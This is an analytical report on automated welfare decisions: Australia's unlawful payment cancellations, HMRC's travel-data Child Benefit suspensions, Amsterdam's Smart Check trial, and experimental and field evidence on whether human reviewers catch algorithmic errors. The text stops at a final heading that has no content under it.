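Many Australians on unemployment benefit have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other set tasks. For most of them, outside agencies under contract to the government set the tasks and report any failures. Since July 2018 a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework has turned those failures into penalties:

1. The agency records a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason.
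2. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia, the federal benefits agency, checks whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If she is, she enters the "penalty zone".
3. In the penalty zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third cancels the benefit, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

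The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. The usual payment in 2025 was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight. Researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

Until April 2022, an official who found a third failure without a reasonable excuse had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law. The government explained that officials could now leave the payment in place if cancelling it would have no practical effect or was otherwise the wrong response, for instance because the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. An official therefore had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling the payment was the right response.

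Officials continued to decide only whether the person had an excuse. Once an official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the cancellations were unlawful because the system left no room for the second decision, whether to cancel, and officials did not attempt it. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, there were 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people.

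A person had assessed every one of these cases before the cancellation, making the kind of evaluative judgement that most of the proposed tests reserve for humans. Only the step from "no excuse" to "cancel" was automated. In the hypothetical hospital case, the programmers turned a "may" into an automatic rule, whereas the Australian program matched the law when it was written and became unlawful when parliament changed one word.

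### How the new word failed to reach the code

DEWR, which drafted the amendment, told the Ombudsman that it was meant to reflect existing practice. The government also told parliament in its memorandum that it expected no change in process. But the wording parliament passed gave officials a broad discretion.

DEWR's policy team and lawyers did not check their assumptions with each other. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the computer cancelled payments, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would require. The policy team expected the amendment to support automated decisions, but the lawyers later said that it was never designed to do so.

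Services Australia nearly caught the mistake. In April 2021, when it saw a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was critically important to meet. It met DEWR on 27 April. In an email about the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes and recorded that Services Australia had identified no impact on its work. The bill went to parliament a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any analysis of how it had satisfied itself about the bill.

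After the law took effect, neither agency's quality checks found the problem. DEWR tested its software against the department's business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that it also tested the software against the law. Services Australia had a system for checking whether decisions had support in legislation, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so its checkers had no reason to flag it. Comparing the cancellations with the department's written procedures would not have exposed the error, because the procedures had not changed either. The error could be found only by rereading the statute and checking what the software did against it.

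Parliament had foreseen some of this, and the same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to make a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, bias and accessibility. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would fit the government's planned general rules on automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department could have made the framework and revised it later. In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, reported in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that consultations on the framework were still to come.

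### From the first legal warning to the pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising DEWR on something else, raise the problem |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff tell the Ombudsman |
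| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary makes a public statement |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins writing to the people affected |

The computer made about 36 of these cancellations a month over the whole period. If the pace was steady, roughly 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers had raised the problem, and more than 100 came after the draft advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but had no doubt that it should have acted on the draft advice. By waiting for certainty, the department left jobseekers to bear the risk that the department was wrong. A pause would have done the department little harm, since it could have imposed any lawful penalties later.

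The computer system did not fully apply the pause. Another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related rule when the pause should have protected them. In February 2025, seven months after these cancellations had stopped, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation.

Two other software errors kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, and the repair caused a third, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system for DEWR and concluded in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Adding an official would not have fixed this, because an official who relied on the computer's count of demerits would have started from a false record.

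### What officials learned by speaking to people

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined whether the decisions leading up to the cancellations were fair. It contains some of the best evidence for involving a human before income stops. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that agencies reported against people in the penalty zone. After talking to the jobseekers, its officials rejected 27% of the reports, about 4,900.

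The reasons were mostly things no computer record would have shown. In a fifth of the rejected reports, a medical condition had kept the person from doing the task. In another fifth, the person had been confused, and had often gone to the right appointment at the wrong time or place. A major personal crisis accounted for one in ten, and homelessness for one in twenty. In 7%, there had been no failure at all, for example because nobody had properly told the person about the appointment.

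The pattern was similar earlier in the process. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who had reached five demerits and found that 51% of them were not capable of meeting the requirements the agencies had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noticed that the agencies' notes often had little detail, so the result depended a lot on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met. The conversations were therefore worth having, but they probably missed some people who found it hard to explain themselves.

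They also came too late to prevent payments from stopping. As soon as an agency records a failure by someone in the penalty zone, the system automatically suspends her payment until she gets back in touch or gives a valid reason. People with fewer demerits get five working days to do so before a suspension begins. A human was therefore involved before payments were cancelled but only after they were suspended, and if 27% of the reported failures were unfounded, many people went without money for no good reason. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the decision belonged to DEWR.

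Suspensions are also far more common than the penalties that have attracted the lawyers' attention. In 2023–24, agencies suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people, more than 100 times the 6,895 who suffered a financial penalty. The unlawful cancellations were a small part of that smaller group. Most suspensions end with full back payment.

Services Australia's template letter to people who lose their benefit states that they had no reasonable excuse, but does not explain why the agency rejected the excuse they gave. An official is supposed to explain the decision by telephone, but in one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official did not mention the right to a review.

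### Compensation and the return of the penalties

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. It reviewed all 964 cases and by 1 December 2025 had recommended compensation in 651 (68%). An official had already rejected these people's excuses. If the department's reviewers were right, about two in three people would have kept their income had an official considered using the discretion, which none did. The reviewers may have been more generous than officials would have been at the time, because the department was by then under public criticism.

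Of the 651 people, 604 had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. That is close to four weeks' benefit at the basic rate, so the payments did little more than replace the missing money. Anyone who had borrowed to pay the rent or paid a late fee had to claim for that separately, and by December nobody had. DEWR considers this arrangement fair because the compensation scheme covers only actual losses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman disagreed, arguing that all the cancellations were unlawful and that the department should have asked people about all their losses before deciding what to pay.

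The department could not decide 361 cases from its own records, so it wrote to those people for more information. Only 54 replied, and it recommended compensation for 37 of them. It later searched its records again and found grounds for paying another 11. The rest got nothing, mostly because they had not replied, and the original penalty had also been for not doing what letters asked. The department's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened or what the official had decided, so it is not surprising that few could supply evidence about a month up to three years earlier.

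In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (17 December 2025), DEWR announced money for further compensation and promised to add human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. It also promised to remove automation "where required by law", which leaves automation in place where the law does not require its removal.

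The penalties are coming back in stages. According to the Australian Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026), a political party's critical account, from 26 October 2026 the department would again be able to suspend people who refuse work and cancel the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. The trade publication People Matters reported that the restart depended on assurance work and system testing. On 19 October the department confirmed that it would resume some of the paused powers. DEWR's *Announcements* page also lists an "invite to claim" approach to compensation, so people will presumably have to respond to an invitation again.

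The four-week rule affects far more people than the one that led to the 964 cases. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in a single year before the pause. Some of the people affected had found work and no longer needed the benefit, so the figure does not measure harm. But the records do not distinguish them from people who were ill, homeless or without a phone. The software also applied this rule incorrectly, starting the four weeks too early and so giving people two days less than the law allowed.

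### Travel records and Child Benefit in Britain

The British case went wrong without any change in the law. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents must normally live in the United Kingdom but do not have to confirm this regularly, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC may keep receiving money until the child turns 16. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending.

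HMRC used travel records to look for such families. The Home Office, the interior ministry, holds the passenger details that airlines send before departure. In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent it the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and it returned those who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that this data match could not prove that anyone had emigrated. The records show that a person planned to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left and never returned.

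Experienced HMRC staff therefore looked up each person in the payroll tax records. If someone had kept working in Britain, staff dropped the case and their payments continued. This took judgement, because a payroll entry might be an occupational pension or come from an international employer. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible.

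Based on these results, HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use staff experienced in tax credit compliance, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary staff. HMRC judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop in May. No senior official was in charge of the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the change, and HMRC did not have to report changes made after the pilot.

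The authority also sent everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, compared with 14 questions on the pilot's form. Parents had to find bank statements, travel bookings, a letter from a school and a summary from their doctor while their payments were stopped.

By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that those caught included parents in Northern Ireland who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and over the land border, where no airline recorded their return. Others had flown out and taken a ferry back. HMRC suspected some parents because of absences before their child was born. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme in seven months.

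HMRC insists that it did not automate these decisions, because staff suspended each payment by hand and could take other circumstances into account. That may be true, but their involvement was not substantive. They had the power to leave a payment alone but lacked the information to know when they should. They had only a travel record in front of them, and could not tell from it whether a family was in Spain or Belfast. In thousands of cases they could have found out from the payroll record, which was in another of HMRC's own systems.

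### What the two success rates measure

The audit office compared the stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period of travel searched | 12 months | Five years |
| Payroll check | Full, before suspension | Simplified, after suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
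| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing check does not explain the whole difference between the pilot's 61% and the rollout's 38%, because the 61% leaves out the people whom the payroll check had already cleared and the 38% includes them. Excluding them from both figures gives 61% for the pilot and 49% for the rollout, while including them in both gives 54% and 38%. The rollout therefore did worse by 12 to 16 percentage points, rather than 23.

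Even these fairer comparisons mix several changes. The longer travel period brought in people who had been away years earlier and had long since come home, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. When the complaints started, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains the lower rate, and the National Audit Office agrees that it probably made eligibility easier to confirm. Some families living abroad may therefore have kept their benefit, in which case 38% is too low. But HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and the outcome figures do not show how many of the "confirmed ineligible" were in this group. If some of them were living in Britain and had missed the letter, both rates are too high.

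HMRC suspended the benefit of 14,156 families in the rollout whom it later accepted as eligible. If it had run the simplified payroll check before suspending them, it would have spared at least the 5,327 families (38%) whom that check later cleared. It might also have spared some of the other 8,829, because the late check covered only the enquiries that were still open. But no payroll check can clear parents who are self-employed or do not work. Even in the pilot, which used experienced staff, 39% of the people whose money HMRC stopped turned out to be entitled to it. HMRC took the other 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend first and ask afterwards.

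### The savings, the compensation and the new procedure

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October 2025. Within weeks it had run a simpler payroll check on all the enquiries still open and automatically restored 5,327 payments that had been stopped because of computer records. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, but from many more cases. It had also forecast savings of £366 million over the five years to 2029–30, a return of about £14 for every pound spent. The government usually asks for at least £3. HMRC still expects the long-term savings to be about the same, but it hasn't yet included the cost of putting things right.

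Fifty-one people shared £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each, on top of the payments that HMRC restored. They had to show financial loss or distress to qualify. HMRC regards the low sum and the small number of complaints as signs that the scheme had limited effects on claimants. They could equally mean that few parents knew they could ask for compensation, or thought it worth the trouble after filling in 14 pages. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so it loses almost £360 over eight weeks without the benefit, which some households will hardly notice but which will cause others to miss a rent payment.

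The second rollout began in March 2026 with a different order of steps:

1. Staff check the payroll records and other internal systems, and drop the case if these show that the family is eligible.
2. HMRC writes to the remaining parents, who have a month to reply while the payments continue.
3. If a parent does not reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and gives her another month.
4. Only then does it decide whether to end the claim.

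Parents now need two kinds of evidence rather than four and can send them online. The Home Office has added ferry and rail journeys to its data, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. For the first few months, HMRC also rang and texted parents to see whether they had understood the letter, and a separate team checked how each case was handled.

HMRC began with 50 new cases a week and increased this to 100 in late April. At that rate it would open about 5,200 cases a year, far fewer than it needs to make the savings it has forecast. The procedure has worked while staff have had time to telephone people. The original scheme also did well while it was small, and went wrong when HMRC expanded it with less experienced staff. HMRC should be able to keep giving a month's notice as it expands, because this takes no staff time, but it may not be able to keep telephoning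 people.

Paying for another month, at £27.05 a week, costs about £108 for each one-child family that has really left, which HMRC can try to reclaim. If HMRC repeated the first rollout with the new procedure, an extra month for 9,010 ineligible families with one child each would cost just under £1 million, less than 2% of the £60 million that rollout saved.

### Errors that a human check would not catch

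Both cases may make automation look worse than it is compared with the available alternatives. Australia's age pension shows how much money can be paid incorrectly even when no penalty, fraud check or suspicion is involved. The national auditor's estimates, mentioned earlier, total A$5 billion over three years, mostly in overpayments. Pension payments depend on people's savings, earnings and living arrangements, all of which change. If a pensioner does not report that her savings have shrunk, the computer applies the correct formula to an outdated figure and pays her too little.

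An official who reviewed that pension would see the same out-of-date figure and approve it. A program that received her bank balance every month might correct the pension, and because the correction would raise her income, it could be made without human approval even under the benefit test. For the overpayments, a prompt automatic correction of a few dollars would often do less harm than a large debt two years later. These cases support better data and more automation, if it is done carefully. But the estimates do not separate the causes of the errors, so they cannot show how much automation would help.

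The same caution applies to New Zealand, where wrongful benefit suspensions came to light in August 2026. They support automation only to the extent that manual processing caused them, which can be hard to determine. If a clerk leaves a medical certificate in a queue for a week and a program then suspends the claimant because it finds no certificate, one auditor might blame the clerical delay and recommend that a computer read the certificates. Another might blame the program for treating an unread document as a missing one, and recommend that somebody check the queue first. Each would have identified part of the cause. The distinction matters for the country's 2026 Act, which lets a computer suspend people whose replies it cannot find.

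### Amsterdam's model against its caseworkers

The fairest way to judge a program is to compare it with the people it would replace, on the same kind of work. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a statistical model for choosing which welfare applications an investigator should examine. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the comparison in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

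After the childcare benefits affair, the city took unusual care. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, chose a model whose scores people could explain, and tested it for bias. Early versions still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the designers changed the weight of different groups in the training data.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved an investigation. It was biased again, this time against women and people with Dutch nationality. The city abandoned the project that November.

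To see why flagging more people is a failure, suppose caseworkers send 100 applications to investigators, who find problems in 40. A model sends 130, and the investigators find problems only in the same 40. Thirty more people have had to open their bank accounts to an investigator who found nothing wrong, and some will have waited longer for their first payment.

The model did not do better than the caseworkers, but one short trial of one model cannot show that caseworkers are always better at this, or even that these caseworkers were good at it. A later model might have done better than they did. The trial does show that careful design and testing on past data did not predict how the model would behave with new applicants. Amsterdam found this out before the model had affected many people, and acted on the result. HMRC also ran a pilot, but then expanded a procedure it had not tested.

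### Harm that agencies do not record

Audits work best when the answer is in a document. The Ombudsman had to use its powers to find the email of April 2021, and the National Audit Office had to recalculate HMRC's results before anyone could compare the two stages properly. Auditors can also examine every case on a list, whereas a court hears only the cases of people who sue.

But auditors and ombudsmen can count only what somebody has recorded. DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many of the agencies' decisions jobseekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or the outcomes of their complaints about agencies, because its system did not store this information in a usable form. It began recording complaint outcomes in March 2025. HMRC could not say how long families had waited for their money on average, or how many had received the 14-page letter. It must have worked out how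 many weeks each family had missed, because it backdated the payments it restored, but it had never combined the figures.

HMRC can compare £60 million of savings with the cost of its staff, but the months that 14,156 eligible families spent without some or all of their benefit are not counted anywhere. An authority that judged the scheme by its accounts would therefore conclude that it had gone well. The National Audit Office did not examine individual claims, so it could report what parents had told journalists about the stress and loss of income, but not how many had fallen into debt.

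Better records would not be expensive. For each suspension, an authority could record the dates the money stopped and restarted, whether anyone had spoken to the claimant, and why the decision changed. If 600 of 1,000 suspensions proved wrong and lasted 40 days on average, the authority would know that it had left entitled people without a payment for a total of 24,000 days. A minister could then weigh that total against the savings, and an auditor could check whether it fell after a change in procedure.

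These records would still miss people who never got back in touch. About 300 of the Australians whom DEWR asked for information did not answer, and HMRC ended the benefit of parents who did not reply. Both agencies list their cases as closed. To learn how many had been entitled to the money, an auditor would have to trace a sample of perhaps 200 people.

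## Experiments and field studies on people who check machines

The audit of HMRC's Child Benefit scheme showed that staff had too little information to judge the payments they suspended. It could not easily show what they would have done with more time or better records. Experimenters can vary time and records separately, and they know which of the machine's answers are wrong. Most of the experiments described here concern schools, hiring, lending and policing rather than benefits, but their participants, like benefits officials, receive a computer's proposed answer and may reject it.

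### Too much trust and too little

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews this research and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when an official overlooks an underpaid pensioner whom the program didn't flag. They make a commission error when they act on a false alarm despite evidence against it, as when an official stops a payment because of a false flag.

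People can also trust a machine too little. After seeing a program make mistakes, they may ignore it even when it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies have mostly found automation bias in tasks with an answer a person could discover, such as which part of a machine has failed, and algorithm aversion in prediction tasks, such as judging which students will do well. Whether a man earned €190 or €1,900 last month is something a person could discover. Experiments that ask for predictions about future teachers, employees and borrowers may therefore understate how readily a benefits official would accept a wrong wage figure.

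### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested automation bias in the Netherlands by asking people to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

In the first experiment, 605 citizens were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 citizens, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

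The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who again showed no automation bias, but did not show the stereotype effect either. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and may be more careful about how their answers look.

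"No automation bias" here means only that people were no more likely to follow a wrong prediction from an algorithm than from an expert. If 60 out of 100 people follow a wrong prediction from an algorithm, and 60 out of another 100 follow the same prediction from an expert, there is no automation bias, even though most people in both groups made a mistake. The experiments are good evidence of no automation bias in this task, but much weaker evidence that officials would catch an algorithm's errors, which is what matters to a claimant whose payments have stopped.

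Dutch police officers behaved similarly to the citizens. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers advice from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the advice did not affect their trust. The researchers conclude that officers can reject faulty advice, but that fair advice will do little to correct an officer who is already biased.

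The danger for a claimant is that the official and the program make the same mistake. If an official already suspects people from a certain district, a false flag on someone who lives there will seem to confirm her suspicion. Her review is then hardly an independent check on the program.

### A biased adviser in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried out human oversight on people who hire and lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three stages:

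1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained statistical models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.
3. A total of 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

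The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Those who used a generic model were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and their screen showed how much each characteristic added to an applicant's grade.

Professionals who used the generic model were as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair one. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic models favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and people who used them discriminated against women and Italians. The warning and the breakdown of the grade did not prevent this.

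The professionals often went against the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore speak of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People who go against the machine almost half the time would look independent in an authority's statistics, but these professionals still passed on its discrimination, and they were not especially likely to disagree with it when it was unfair.

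Money may explain part of the result. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, fair or generic, than they did by choosing for themselves. Someone who accepted biased advice may have noticed the bias and wanted the higher payment. In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants likewise said that in their jobs they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. An official in an authority with a savings target may be just as unwilling to challenge a doubtful overpayment debt.

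The sums were small (about €6 on average for the human resources staff), and nobody met an applicant or faced lasting consequences from the decisions. The researchers also tested the models on the data used to build them, holding back a different part each time, so the models may be less accurate than they appear. The interviewed professionals wanted guidance on when to override the advice and feedback on whether they had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, likewise recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether this would help.

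### Screeners who overruled a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records of earlier contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

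The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding wrong values into the model, often a zero in place of the recorded value. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score staff had seen with the score they should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the model. They left out calls the law required staff to investigate.

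If staff had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. They did not:

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, true score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with displayed score 11–15 | Around 30% |
| All cases displayed as needing approval to drop | 66% |
| Cases wrongly displayed that way | 57% |

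Later visits supported the staff's judgement about the scores that were too low. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the model had understated, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at recognizing scores that were too high. They dropped wrongly flagged cases more often than correctly flagged ones, but 57% of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since the errors were often small and staff had to consider more than the score. When an inflated score was below the top of the scale, staff showed no clear sign of discounting it.

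A wrongful income cut usually resembles a risk score that is too high, because the computer makes a person look more suspicious than she is. Child welfare hotline staff have a strong reason to question a low score, since they might otherwise leave a child in danger. Benefits officials may have no comparable reason to question a high one, especially if their managers count the money they recover. Their checking could therefore be weakest where claimants need it most, although only a study of benefits officials could establish this.

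De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the displayed score against the corrected score, which is still a prediction and can be wrong about a particular family. They also studied past events, so they could not vary the working conditions to find out why the staff did well.

### What an override rate can show

Authorities that want to prove their officials decide for themselves often count how often officials override the program. A Polish case shows why that figure is hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The profiles did not affect the benefit itself. Staff interviewed each person, and the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had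 22 preset answers. The program placed 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

The program was supposed to advise, and staff could refuse its result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases, mainly because they lacked the time to think about individual decisions. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

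An override rate depends on how often the program is wrong (*e*), the share of its wrong proposals that officials reverse (*h*), and the share of its correct proposals that they reverse (*f*).

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One known figure cannot determine three unknown ones. In the following invented offices, a program proposes 1,000 cuts and officials reverse 10 of them.

| Office | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones reversed | Correct ones reversed | Override rate |
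|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| B | 300 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |

The officials in office A found every mistake, those in office B let 290 wrongful cuts through, and those in office C only made things worse. The hiring and lending experiment shows that a high override rate is no easier to interpret.

The staff's lack of time and fear of supervisors, rather than the rate alone, make deference likely in Poland. Finding out how many profiles were wrong would have required examining the program. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the Algorithms Misleading?), note that restricted access to such algorithms makes it difficult to judge their credibility. Complaints were also unlikely to reveal mistakes. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices,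 had to recommend that unemployed people be able to appeal against their profile.

Override statistics can also miss decisions that people make. The Polish counsellors turned what a person said into one of the preset answers, and by choosing a different answer they could change the points without overriding the program's result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its answers. The ministry presented this as a protection against abuse, but it made it hard for unemployed people to object. Someone whose illness the counsellor had recorded as a lack of motivation might never find out.

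An authority can measure checking more directly by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 50 invented files, each with a known mistake, into the 1,000 real proposals. Nobody loses money if officials miss one of these mistakes, because the files are invented. If officials stop 40 of the 50, they catch about 80% of that kind of mistake. A separate team could also decide a random sample of the real cases again without knowing the first officials' decisions, which would show how often those officials reversed correct proposals.

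### Human judgement before the calculation

In Germany's job centres, human judgement enters the process at an earlier stage. ALLEGRO, a rule-based system introduced in 2014, calculates the basic unemployment benefit. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, draws on about 30 administrative and legal documents and six interviews conducted in 2019 with two employees of the federal employment agency, a job centre employee, a business consultant and two people who received the benefit.

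Job centre staff enter the facts, many of which require judgement. An official may have to decide whether a claimant's home is too large to keep while on benefit, or whether a flatmate is really a partner whose income counts. ALLEGRO then calculates the amount. The official checks the result, sometimes with a colleague, before the payment goes out. Staff also still decide on sanctions.

Well and colleagues conclude that the system leaves officials broad discretion. Their evidence shows that officials have a chance to correct the computer, but not how often they do or whether they catch its mistakes. Most of the interviewees worked in or around the administration, and the agency would not let the researchers speak to the developers. About a third of municipalities did not use the agency's software, so the findings do not apply to them.

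ALLEGRO's handling of data matches is a good model for other authorities. Every three months, a separate system compares benefit records with pension insurance records. An employee then examines each case where someone seems to receive both payments and decides whether it needs a fraud investigation. It is less clear whether front-line staff can challenge wrong data from another agency.

The process could still be harsh with officials in charge. The two benefit recipients told the researchers that documents had gone missing and that staff had pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. When customs officers suspect someone of undeclared work, they can ask whether that person receives benefits, and the job centre may then start calling her in for interviews at short notice. The consultant approved of this, saying that people gave up their benefit after two or three such calls.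 Some of them may have been working illegally, but nobody had to prove it, and they had no formal decision to contest.

TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that the people doing oversight have "fitting intentions", know what to do or are able to do it. The German interviews are too few to establish how common bad treatment was, but they show that an official can have time, information and power and still use them against the claimant.

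### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them.
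3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to notice.

Green would make the agency responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly concludes that authorities should rely on human monitors only where they have shown that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

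The second premise is too sweeping, since staff in Allegheny County did overrule some faulty scores. But the argument still holds if agencies assume, without checking, that staff catch errors, and if rules reward agencies for assuming so. Article 22 of the GDPR is one such rule, because it applies only to "solely" automated decisions.

Green's fourth step also creates a problem for another defence of oversight. Corrêa (2025) identifies several claims in the literature about how oversight makes AI fairer, including that it reduces bias and error and that it makes a natural person accountable. The experiments test only the first of these. An official can be accountable for a decision even if she was unlikely to improve it. But if her employer gave her nine seconds for each of 400 suspensions, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for them, and the person who set that pace should answer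 for them instead.

### The conditions for effective checking

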